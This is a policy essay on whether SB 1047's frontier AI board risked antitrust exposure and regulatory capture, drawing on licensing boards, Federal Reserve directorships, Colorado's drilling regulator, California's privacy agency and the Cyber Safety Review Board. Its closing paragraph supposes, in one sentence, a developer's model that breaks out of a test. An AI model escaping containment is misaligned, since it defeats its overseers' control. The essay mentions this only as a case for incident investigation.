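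### When companies regulate their competitors

A board with too many industry members can also break federal antitrust law. States and many of their agencies are normally immune from that law when they restrict competition. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this immunity has limits when people regulate their own market.

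North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015) recounts. It sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Federal Trade Commission found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. The US Supreme Court held that the board could claim antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervised it, because "a controlling number" of its decision-makers were active in the occupation they regulated.

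The justices did not say how many members make a controlling number. Justice Samuel Alito asked in dissent whether it had to be a majority. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission's staff advised that a minority could be enough if it could veto the board's decisions.

SB 1047's board would have been fairly safe. Its industry and open-source members would have held two of the nine seats, and the ban on financial interests would have kept most people with a stake in regulated developers out of the other seven. The risk would have been greater if rules had needed eight votes to pass, because any two members could have blocked one. A state board modeled on the Homeland Security board, where most members were company executives, would almost certainly need active supervision if it made binding decisions.

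In *Opinion No. 15-402* (2015), California Attorney General Kamala Harris and a deputy, Susan Duncan Lee, advised that supervision requires a state official to review the substance of a board's decision, not only its procedure. The official must not be active in the market and must have the power to approve, change or reject the decision. They also suggested changing a board's membership, training members in antitrust law and protecting them from paying damages themselves.

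SB 1047 would have given the board the last word, so if developers had controlled the board, nobody outside the industry could have overturned a refusal. A board that has approval power and is weighted toward industry would therefore need an official above it who could overrule it, such as a cabinet secretary, but that would defeat much of the purpose of having the board.

A board that loses immunity can still win the case, since whoever sues must prove that it illegally restrained trade. A board controlled by closed developers would face the greatest legal risk if it voted to limit the release of model weights. Like the dentists, its members would be restricting people who offered a cheaper alternative to their own product, and they would need good evidence that safety was the reason. SB 1047's ban on financial interests, though awkward, would have kept this risk small, because former employees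 who have sold their shares are no longer active in the market.

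## Regulatory capture and what the record of other boards shows

Conflict-of-interest rules limit what board members may own and earn. An industry can still influence a regulator whose members have no financial stake in it, for example by controlling the facts they see or by helping to elect the official who appoints them. People call this regulatory capture, but they often use the term for any decision a company likes. Judging whether SB 1047's industry seat would have made capture more likely requires a stricter definition and evidence from boards where industries have held seats for decades.

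### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of why regulators serve the companies they regulate. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture," as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have the state keep out competitors than give them cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share of it.

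Stigler's main example was the weight limits that every American state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads, so if the railroads had influenced the limits, they should have been strictest in states where the average rail journey was short. Stigler compared 48 states and found this pattern. Limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better. Together the three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

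This method infers a rule's purpose from who gained by it, which is risky because almost every rule benefits somebody. Stigler conceded that good roads might be a result of heavy trucking as well as a reason for allowing it. The weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are more convincing evidence. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad, and it is hard to see how that distinction protected the roads.

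The same caution applies to AI. An annual audit requirement would enrich auditors and might hurt small developers more than large ones, even if legislators only wanted safer models.

### A stricter test

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, wanted better evidence than this. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

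- describe the public interest specifically enough that someone could show the description to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The public interest is the hardest part to describe because people disagree about it. Carpenter has suggested defining capture as moving policy away from the statute's purpose. This test works badly if the industry shaped the statute, but it would have worked fairly well for SB 1047, which required the agency to base its thresholds on scientific evidence about dangerous models.

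Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a set of AI rules would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $2 billion to follow, for a net gain of $8 billion. If developers weaken the rules so that they prevent $5 billion of harm and cost $1 billion, the public still gains $4 billion. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If developers turn the rules into a barrier that prevents no harm and costs customers $1 billion in higher prices, the capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rules or completely new ones.

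Stigler worried mostly about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think that in recent decades industries have more often tried to weaken rules or stop agencies from enforcing them, which they call corrosive capture. A captured frontier AI board could shut out cheaper rivals by limiting the release of model weights, or it could allow lenient audits.

The table applies the test to some events that could have taken place under SB 1047.

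| Event | What it is |
|---|---|
| A developer proves that a test in the draft audit rules gives random results, and the agency drops the test | Lawful influence, which helps the public too |
| Agency staff who used to work for developers sincerely believe that audits do little good | Shared outlook |
| The agency sets a high threshold because its scientists underestimate smaller models | Ordinary error |
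| Developers hide alarming test results year after year, and the board keeps approving a high threshold | Capture |

A shared outlook counts as what Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture only if companies deliberately spread it for their own gain and the public loses by it. Intent is hard to prove because companies seldom write such plans down. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the bigger problem at present.

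*Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, which covers 41 FDA rules and guidance documents, offers some support for that view. Interest groups that took part in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when they used the same definition of capture. Groups that didn't get what they wanted were more likely to say it had. They may sometimes have been right, because groups also lose and complain when capture is real. But an open-source member who called SB 1047's board captured after losing a vote would have needed more evidence than the loss.

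### Boards that practitioners control

State licensing boards decide who may work as a dentist, an accountant or a barber, and they give the regulated trade far more seats than SB 1047 did. The North Carolina dental board that lost at the Supreme Court in 2015 was typical. For *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, read the statutes behind every such board in the country. She counted 1,790 boards and found that the law required 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of current license holders. Some of those boards license several occupations, and the law required 1,239 boards (69%) to have a majority from a single occupation.

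These figures are for the seats set by statute. To see who came to meetings, Allensworth read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than 80 boards. Massachusetts law gives physician assistants four of the nine seats on their board, but they had been a majority at 84% of its meetings since 2014. License holders have a minority of the statutory seats on the California Board of Accountancy, but they were a majority at every meeting with minutes online. Other boards had left seats for the public empty for years. The public member of South Carolina's dentistry board may not vote on licensing examinations.

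Allensworth could read only published minutes, so nobody knows how common these problems are among all 1,790 boards. The problems are still a warning about unpaid seats like SB 1047's. If a nine-member board needs only five members to meet and a majority of those present to act, three votes can approve a rule. People whose employers want them at the meeting will probably attend more reliably than volunteers who lose a day's pay.

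Allensworth's 2025 book, *The Licensing Racket*, describes how licensing boards use their power. States licensed only a handful of occupations in the 1960s and now license about 300, covering almost 20% of American workers, according to *Book Review* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long criticized licensing. In one of the book's examples, cosmetology boards claimed authority over African-style hair braiding as it became popular. This limited the number of licensed braiders and raised prices, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. This is a plausible case of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because braiding poses little danger to customers and the boards themselves extended the rules. To prove capture, a critic would still have to show that board members meant to protect hairdressers' incomes.

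It is much less clear that the boards' composition caused such rules. Practitioners usually lobby for the licensing law, so the association that persuades legislators to require a license may also persuade them to put its members in charge. The same legislators might have written strict entry rules themselves without a board. Researchers also have few boards outside practitioners' control to use as a comparison.

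Another approach is to test whether boards with more public members behave differently. In a study of state medical boards between 1993 and 2003, published in 2010, the economists Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen found no sign that public oversight affected how often boards disciplined doctors. This is evidence against the hope that a few outsiders will transform a board, but discipline is only part of a board's work, and the study provides little evidence on whether public members make it easier to enter a profession.

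Public members have also rarely had the numbers to win a vote. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues states over licensing rules, complains in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that public members are usually a small minority and that some boards can reach a quorum without any of them. The record therefore shows that token public seats achieve little, but not what a public majority would do. SB 1047's board would have had two of nine seats for people from the regulated field, nearly the reverse of a typical licensing board.

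### Bankers on the boards of Federal Reserve banks

The regional Federal Reserve banks are a closer match because the industry holds a minority of their board seats. Each of the 12 Reserve Banks supervises commercial banks in its district and has nine directors. The district's member banks elect three bankers to represent them and three people from outside banking to represent the public. The Fed's Board of Governors appoints the other three. This mix helps researchers because all nine directors get a prestigious title and have to give time to the role, but only the bankers work for companies that the Fed supervises.

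*Good News for Some Banks* (Adams, 2017) tested whether a board seat is valuable to a director's employer by measuring how companies' share prices moved, relative to the market, around elections and appointments between 1990 and 2009. When a banker won a seat, the share price of the banker's company rose by about 1% on average, based on 104 elections, while the average for nonbankers' companies was a fall of about 0.6%. For a bank worth $10 billion, a 1% rise is $100 million.

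Adams read the minutes of 263 meetings of the New York Fed's board and its committees from 2007 to mid-2013, and found that bankers were more likely to attend when staff were reporting on the financial sector. When bankers bought shares in their own companies while serving on a Reserve Bank's board, the price rose by an average of 1.4% over the next few days, compared with 0.1% when the same group bought shares while off the board. Purchases by directors from outside banking showed no such increase. The difference suggests that investors thought the bankers were better informed while they served, though it doesn't prove that anyone traded on confidential information.

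A developer's employee on a frontier AI board could have a similar advantage. If the employee saw a draft that lowered the threshold to 10^25.4 operations, the company could keep its next training run just below the new limit. California's open-meeting law would soon make the draft public, but a few weeks' notice could matter to a company about to start a large run.

Adams also looked for favoritism in supervision and found that banks were less likely to receive a severe enforcement action from the Fed while one of their executives was on a Reserve Bank's board. This is weaker evidence than the share prices, because a healthy bank might be both more likely to win a seat and less likely to break the rules. Adams tried to correct for this statistically and called the results suggestive.

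The question became topical in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had been a director of the San Francisco Fed, the bank's main supervisor. Adams (2023) argued in *A Directorship at a Federal Reserve Bank Is Good News for Banks* that such seats let banks influence the governance of the institution that supervises them. But a single failure cannot show that Becker's seat made the supervisors lenient, and the Fed's rules keep directors out of decisions about individual banks.

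#### Did taxpayers pay for it?

A rise in one bank's share price is a private benefit that may or may not come at the public's expense. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019), in *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?*, tried to measure the public's loss. When a bank takes more risk, its shareholders keep any gains, but the government's deposit insurance covers part of the loss if the bank fails. Supervisors are supposed to prevent this by making riskier banks borrow less. Lim and colleagues calculated how much extra value each of 411 banks got from this insurance when its assets became riskier, and checked whether the amount changed when the bank gained or lost a director who had served the Fed.

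Gaining such a director raised the benefit from extra risk by about 17%, and losing one lowered it by about 16%. Both figures are relative to a baseline estimate that is not statistically significant on its own, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Lim and colleagues also defined a connection broadly, including people who had left the Fed years earlier and some who had joined a bank only after representing the public at the Fed.

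Lim and colleagues used the planned retirements of seven Reserve Bank presidents, which banks could not control, as a better test of cause and effect. If personal ties to a president had helped a bank, the help should have shrunk when the president left. The researchers compared 26 banks whose directors had served alongside the retiring president with 88 unconnected banks in the same districts, and found that the connected banks' gains from risk fell, mostly in the second year. With so few banks, something else could explain the drop, and the researchers do not claim to have proved a causal link.

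The effect did not seem to depend on having a vote. Results were broadly similar for directors of Reserve Banks and for members of the Fed's advisory councils, which meet a few times a year and only give advice. This complicates the case for a nonvoting industry seat on an AI board. A nonvoting member could not decide a close vote but would still get to know the officials and hear their concerns.

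These findings may not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. In an earlier version of the research, *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2016) argued that connections had biased regulators and that the banks were not trading favors with them. Intent matters less to someone designing a board than to someone accusing a company, because a supervisor who goes easy on a familiar banker harms the public whether or not the banker intended it.

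By contrast, *Banking on trust* (2024) matched banks whose managers were Fed directors in 2023 with similar banks that had no such link, and found only limited evidence that their capital or borrowing differed. The comparison covers one year, but it looks directly at current directors.

Holding a seat probably explains more of the lenient treatment at the Fed than on licensing boards, because Congress fixed the Fed's structure in 1913 and has changed it little since. Recent politics therefore can't have produced both the bankers' seats and the leniency. But Adams found that large banks, and those that had held leadership posts in the American Bankers Association, were more likely to win a seat, and that only about a third of the elections for bankers' seats had more than one candidate. Some of these banks would have had the Fed's attention even without a seat.

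The research also concerns benefits to particular banks. But SB 1047's board would have voted on rules for all covered developers, so a member would have had fewer chances to help one company quietly. The closest parallel in AI would be a board that also heard individual enforcement cases.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took away bankers' votes on who should be a Reserve Bank's president but let them keep their board seats. If Lim and colleagues are right about advisory councils, bankers still get most of the benefit of having those seats.

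### Colorado's oil and gas commission

Colorado offers a test of whether a regulator's membership matters, although the state changed the regulator's purpose as well. Its Oil and Gas Conservation Commission writes drilling rules and decides on permits. Before 2007, the law reserved five of the commission's seven seats for people with industry experience. Legislators cut that to three of nine in 2007. Senate Bill 19-181, passed in 2019, cut it to one and, from July 2020, replaced the part-time commission with a full-time one. The new commission has five voting members, whom the governor appoints with the Senate's consent, and two nonvoting members, who head state agencies, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020).

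| Period | Voting seats for people with industry experience | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2007 law | 5 of 7 | Promote oil and gas production |
| 2007 to 2019 | 3 of 9 | Foster production, balanced against health and the environment |
| Since July 2020 | 1 of 5 | Regulate production so as to protect health, safety and the environment |

The rules became much stricter. In 2014 the old commission refused a request from a group of young people to issue drilling permits only if the drilling would not harm health or the environment. In November 2020 the new commission required most new wells to be at least 2,000 feet from homes and schools, up from 500 feet for homes, although companies can apply for exceptions.

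The new commission still allowed drilling, and it approved the first two development plans to come before it under its new mission (Kiowa County Press, *State regulatory commission approves first two oil and gas development plans*). Nobody seems to have published a like-for-like count of approvals before and after the reform. Such a count would be hard to interpret because companies had filed more than 6,000 drilling applications before the new law passed (Noonan, 2019, *New law, new members, same old standoff confront oil & gas commision*), oil prices collapsed in 2020, and companies probably stopped proposing wells that they expected the commission to reject under the stricter rules.

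The change of mission may explain the stricter rules better than the change of members. The young people sued over the 2014 refusal, but the Colorado Supreme Court sided with the commission in January 2019 because the law then required the commission to foster production as well as protect health. Even a commission full of environmentalists would have had trouble adopting the proposal under that law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 19-181* (2019) rewrote the law three months later. Besides changing the commission's powers and membership, the bill listed specific measures against methane leaks, such as continuous monitoring at large sites.

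The politics had also changed. In November 2018 Democrats won control of both houses of the legislature and kept the governor's office. In the same election, voters rejected a ballot measure that would have kept new wells 2,500 feet from homes, so legislators had reason to seek a less restrictive measure. They changed the commission's membership, its mission and the powers of local governments in a single act, and the same officials then chose the new commissioners.

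Colorado almost provided a more useful comparison. The old part-time commission was supposed to finish the main rules by July 1, 2020, just before the full-time members took over, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2020). That would have shown what a part-time board would do under the new mission. But the rulemaking was contentious and fell behind schedule, with environmental groups demanding a halt to new permits until the state had updated its safety rules, so the full-time commission adopted the most important rules. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Colorado Oil & Gas Conservation Commission SB 19-181 Rulemaking* (2021) lists what it had adopted by December 2020.

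The statute's instructions to an AI regulator deserve at least as much attention as the seats on its board. If SB 1047 had required the agency to foster California's AI industry, even a board of safety experts would have had to take that goal into account.

### How companies influence AI policy now

No AI board has a long enough record to study, so the evidence on AI concerns legislators and agencies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early attempt to map industry influence, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others, and most of these outcomes would be corrosive capture.

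Wei and colleagues also counted the interviews in which each way of influencing policy came up. The table's last column is an estimate of what a seat on a board like SB 1047's would add.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What a board seat would add |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 | Little, because the board could vote only on the agency's drafts |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Regular contact with agency staff, but little influence over legislators |
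| Academic capture: shaping research through funding | 10 | Nothing directly |
| Information management: controlling what officials know | 9 | A lot, if colleagues rely on the member for technical facts |
| Cultural capture through status: officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 | A lot, because members work together for years |
| Media capture: shaping news coverage | 7 | Some extra authority when speaking to reporters |

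The study is a good list of things to watch for, but it doesn't reliably measure how much influence companies have, because it reports what a small number of experts believed in 2024. A channel that came up often may be easier to notice than one that came up rarely.

Companies could influence a board without holding a seat on it by funding academics. SB 1047 reserved two seats for academics and another for an AI safety expert, who might well have been an academic too. Many AI researchers depend on developers for grants, computing power or access to models. A company that funded several of the likely candidates could have gained more from those three seats than from the industry seat, where people would have expected bias.

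Lobbying has grown quickly since then. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though on many subjects besides AI. These disclosures indicate how much effort companies made, but they omit most lobbying in state capitals.

In 2025 many technology companies and investors supported a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters got part of what they wanted in December, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A seat on a state board would not have helped them in either campaign.

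Campaign money is newer and larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 and raised about $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, as a state legislator. Meta set up its own group to support candidates for state office in California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Developers are funding opposing sides, which makes it harder for any of them to capture policy for the industry as a whole.

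#### Testing two state laws for capture

New York's RAISE Act shows how difficult Carpenter and Moss's test is to apply. Legislators passed the bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it, and she signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that cut that maximum to $1 million and brought much of the text closer to California's SB 53.

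The companies clearly acted, and the law changed in the direction they wanted, but it is debatable whether the changes went against the public interest. Smaller fines deter less, particularly for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, but matching California's law saves developers from following two sets of rules. The final version also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days, and created a state office to oversee developers. People who agree on all these facts could reasonably call the amendments either weak capture or ordinary compromise.

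Company support for a bill is just as ambiguous. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it was already publishing a safety framework of the kind the bill would require, so the law would change little for Anthropic but make its competitors publish one too. Stigler might have seen this as an industry leader acquiring regulation for its own benefit. Under the stricter test, a benefit to Anthropic is not enough to show capture, because a rule that makes every large developer disclose its safety plans can also serve the public. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. That would have reduced duplication but left California with less control over what developers had to do.

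#### What a seat would be worth to a company

A seat on SB 1047's board would have given the industry an early view of drafts, years of contact with officials and a trusted voice on technical facts. The Federal Reserve research suggests that these advantages are valuable even without a vote. On the FDA's drug committees, members with ties only to a drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug, which suggests that a vote adds to a seat's value.

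But a company that wanted to control the board would have gained more by spending on the governor's election than by seeking the industry seat. The seat carried one vote of nine, while the governor could control both a majority of the board and the agency that wrote the drafts. California limits direct donations to candidates for governor, but independent groups can spend as much as they like. A rule against industry members would not have stopped a company from seeking influence this way. Neither would Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy of giving an outside group a seat, because the governor would have chosen that member too.

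The industry seat at least made its holder's ties obvious. Other members would have known the industry member's background and could have discounted the member's advice, and reporters could have compared the member's votes with what developers wanted. It is much harder to tell how a grant influences an academic, or what a governor's appointee has heard about the governor's donors.

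## Whether a board makes a regulator more effective

A board that resists capture may still take years to agree on a rule, misunderstand the technology or let violations go unpunished. An agency with a single director might do better. Whether a board makes a regulator more effective depends on what people mean by "effective", and a board may do well on some of the five measures in this table and badly on others.

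| Measure | How to test it on a frontier AI regulator | How a board might help | How a board might hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months from a legal deadline or serious incident to a rule or order | Rarely helps | Drafts wait for a meeting and a majority |
| Technical quality | Whether thresholds and tests pick out the dangerous models | Members with different expertise catch mistakes | Members compromise on a number nobody can justify |
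| Enforcement | Share of violations found, and penalties compared with what the violations earned | Staff can't quietly drop a case against a powerful company | Members split over hard cases |
| Stability | How much the rules change after an election | Several officials' appointees overlap | Deadlock preserves bad rules too |
| Public trust | Whether people who lose a decision still accept it | Members argue and vote in public | Open feuds and conflicts of interest put people off |

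Speed and stability conflict because both depend on how many people must agree. A rule that needs five votes is hard to reverse after an election but also hard to adopt. Delay does more harm in frontier AI than in most fields. Suppose better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A computing-power threshold that was right when the agency drafted it would be 2.3 times the right level after nine months and 27 times the right level after three years.

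### Commissions and single directors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out why a group can judge better than one person. If each board member has a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a proposed threshold is better than the old one, and members make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time on a five-member board and 90% of the time on a nine-member board.

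But members of SB 1047's board would have made many of the same mistakes, because all nine would have read the same agency draft. If they simply followed the agency's analysis half the time, and that analysis was right 70% of the time, the board would be right only 80% of the time. To get much benefit from its size, a board needs its own sources of information.

Experiments support part of Condorcet's argument. In a 2005 study, the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan asked Princeton students to steer a simulated economy by setting its interest rate, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of five. The groups made better decisions and, surprisingly, didn't wait for more data before acting. In a later experiment, Blinder and Morgan found little difference between groups of four and groups of eight. This suggests that Wiener's expansion of the board from five members to nine mattered more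 for the expertise it added than for the extra votes. But nobody lobbied the students, and they all wanted the same high score, whereas members of an AI board would disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Real agencies are harder to compare, because legislators don't choose between commissions and single directors at random. They may prefer a commission for subjects on which the parties distrust each other, where progress would be slow under any structure.

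The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required rules from agencies led by one person and from agencies led by several members. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has one director, issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, just before the legal deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which has five members, took until August 2022 to finish a rule on how companies compare executives' pay with company performance. The commission had many more rules to write, so this is only weak evidence that its structure slowed it down.

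Regulators led by a single director and those led by a commission have both abandoned their own rules. In 2017 the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required payday lenders to check that borrowers could afford to repay, and in 2020 a director appointed by President Trump revoked the requirement. In March 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission voted to stop defending a climate disclosure rule that it had adopted by a 3–2 vote a year earlier.

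In the 2003 book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, the political scientist David Lewis studied federal agencies created after 1946. Agencies with features that limit the president's control, such as a commission or fixed terms, tended to survive longer. An agency can survive without doing its job well, so this is evidence about stability rather than overall performance.

A commission can also stop working when too many of its seats are empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member federal body, hears appeals from government employees who lose their jobs. It lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and a backlog of about 3,800 cases built up. An agency with one head can usually carry on under an acting director. Empty seats could have stalled SB 1047's board in the same way.

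### California's privacy agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency is the closest comparison for a state AI board, because a board runs it and it regulates many of the same companies. Voters created it in November 2020 by passing Proposition 24. The governor appoints two of the board's five members, including the chair, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. None of them therefore controls a majority, although each can dismiss their own appointees at will. Members need experience in privacy, technology and consumer rights, but no seat is reserved for industry or any other group.

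#### How long the rules took

Proposition 24 required the agency to adopt its rules by July 1, 2022. The first board members took their seats in 2021 and had to build a staff from nothing. Their first set of rules took effect on March 29, 2023, almost nine months after the deadline. The California Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that businesses should still get the year to prepare that they would have had under the original deadline. A judge postponed enforcement of the new rules until March 2024, but an appeals court reversed that decision in February, a few weeks before the postponement was due to end.

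In July 2025, three years late, the board adopted the hardest rules, which covered risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. They took effect in January 2026, but the largest businesses don't have to certify their first cybersecurity audits until April 1, 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030, according to the consulting firm Ankura's *California's Cybersecurity Audit Rules* (2026). The 2028 deadline is more than seven years after the vote on Proposition 24.

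The agency did get audit rules with some force. *Two Certifications, Two Signatures* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that an executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the company completed the audit and did not improperly influence the auditor. But the same timetable would be too slow for a frontier AI regulator.

New York's experience suggests that a single official can make rules faster than a board. The head of its Department of Financial Services proposed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in September 2016, and they took effect in March 2017, less than six months later. The cybersecurity audit rules from California's board took effect more than 13 months after they were formally proposed, which followed over a year of public drafts. New York's task was easier, because its department already supervised the companies and its rules covered a single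 industry. The board probably accounts for some of the difference, but nobody can say how much.

#### The dispute over automated decisions

The 2025 dispute concerned software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In November 2024 the board voted 4–1 to propose rules that would require businesses to tell people about such software and often let them opt out. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, cast the one vote against. He thought the draft was so broad that it would cover ordinary uses of software.

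The Chamber of Commerce and technology companies complained about the cost and argued that the agency had no authority to regulate AI in general. Eighteen legislators made a similar argument in February 2025. On April 4 board members discussed narrowing the draft, and on April 23 Governor Newsom warned them in a letter that the rules could harm innovation. The board agreed to major cuts on May 1 and adopted the final version unanimously on July 24. The deadline also helped the opponents, because a California agency normally has to finish a rule within one year of its public notice or start again.

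The board removed every mention of artificial intelligence. It limited the automated-decision rules to technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment, which excluded tools that only help a person decide. It also removed targeted advertising, the profiling of people in public places, and decisions about insurance and criminal justice, but kept decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Agency staff estimated that the May changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

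Unions and privacy groups objected that the board had given in to industry. The narrower rules are easier to apply, but a company can now avoid them by having a qualified employee review each decision. Newsom's letter can't be the whole explanation, because members had started discussing cuts almost three weeks before it, and the governor had appointed only two of the five. The board's structure made members argue about the cuts and vote on them in public, but it did not protect the original draft from political pressure. With a single director, a governor could have asked for the same changes privately.

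#### The agency's enforcement record

The California Privacy Protection Agency could enforce its main privacy law from July 2023. Its staff investigate companies, and its board reviews each case and decides the outcome, according to the agency's *Board decisions*. In March 2025 the agency announced its first fine under that law, $632,500 against Honda.

In November 2026 CalPrivacy announced four fines in ten days, all for failing to let people properly opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising. The table uses figures from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026).

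| Company | Fine | One of the alleged violations |
|---|---|---|
| FedEx | $2,975,000 | Said it did not sell or share personal data, although its website ran advertising trackers |
| Hertz | $1,550,000 | For a time, ignored browser signals that tell websites not to share data |
| Polaris | $910,986 | Made people verify their email addresses before they could opt out |
| Filson | $217,987, reduced because it could not pay more | Offered three ways to make a privacy request, none of which worked |

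The fines total about $5.7 million. FedEx takes in roughly $90 billion a year, so its $2.975 million fine equals about 17 minutes of revenue. The orders may have more effect than the fines. For three years FedEx must check its websites for trackers at least quarterly and test whether its opt-out settings work, according to the law firm Hunton's *CalPrivacy Fines FedEx $2.975 Million for CCPA Violations Involving Online Tracking* (2026). Hunton also notes that companies have had to honor browser opt-out signals since 2020, so the agency was enforcing a fairly old rule.

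Smaller cases take up much of the agency's work. In August the board approved a $116,490 penalty against LocateSmarter, a data broker, which is a company that sells personal information about people it doesn't deal with directly. LocateSmarter had failed to register with the state and had asked people for part of their Social Security numbers before letting them opt out (Mondaq, *California Brings First CCPA And Delete Act Enforcement Action Against Data Broker*, 2026). A Virginia data broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late (Law360, *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*).

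California's attorney general, a single elected official who enforces the same privacy law, is a useful comparison. The attorney general's first public penalty, $1.2 million from the cosmetics chain Sephora, came 25 months after enforcement began in 2020, while the privacy agency took 20 months to reach its first fine. The attorney general was at a disadvantage because companies then had 30 days to fix a violation before the state could sue.

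Minnesota's attorney general brought a first case under the state's privacy law in only 16 months, a $150,000 settlement with Polaris. But the case came from a joint investigation with California's agency, according to the law firm Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026). In this small sample, a board seems to slow enforcement much less than rulemaking. This is plausible because staff investigate, and most cases reach the board as settlements that members only have to approve.

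The California Privacy Protection Agency also works in public. Its *November 5* (2026) lists draft rules, the reasons for them and presentations by four outside speakers for a two-day board meeting in November 2026. A week later the agency invited comments on proposed rules for auditing data brokers. Under the proposal, auditors could not assess systems they had helped design or rely mainly on managers' assurances, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026). A frontier AI regulator would need very similar rules for auditors, so California already has a board with relevant experience.

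Nobody yet knows whether the board makes privacy policy more stable, because Newsom has been governor for the agency's whole existence. Newsom's successor will be able to replace the chair and one other member immediately, but not the other three.

### A board that investigated incidents

The federal Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major computer security failures. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. About half of its roughly 15 members were government officials, and most of the rest worked for companies such as Google, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The board could not make rules, fine anyone or force a company to hand over documents.

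Its best-known investigation concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China stole email from 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the board's deputy chair, stayed out of the investigation because Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and by then ran a think tank, served as acting deputy chair.

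The board published its report in April 2024, less than eight months after announcing the investigation. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. After board members repeatedly questioned Microsoft about its public explanation of how the hackers got a crucial digital key, the company finally corrected that explanation in March 2024, admitting it had no evidence for its leading theory. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

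This was a success in speed and technical quality, and members from industry probably helped because they knew which questions to ask. Recusal worked because the board was investigating one company and had plenty of other members. An AI incident board could work the same way. If a closed developer's model broke out of a test, engineers from other developers and an open-source security specialist could investigate, while anyone with a stake in that developer recused themselves. Such investigations would suit industry and open-source members better than voting on rules that affect all of them.

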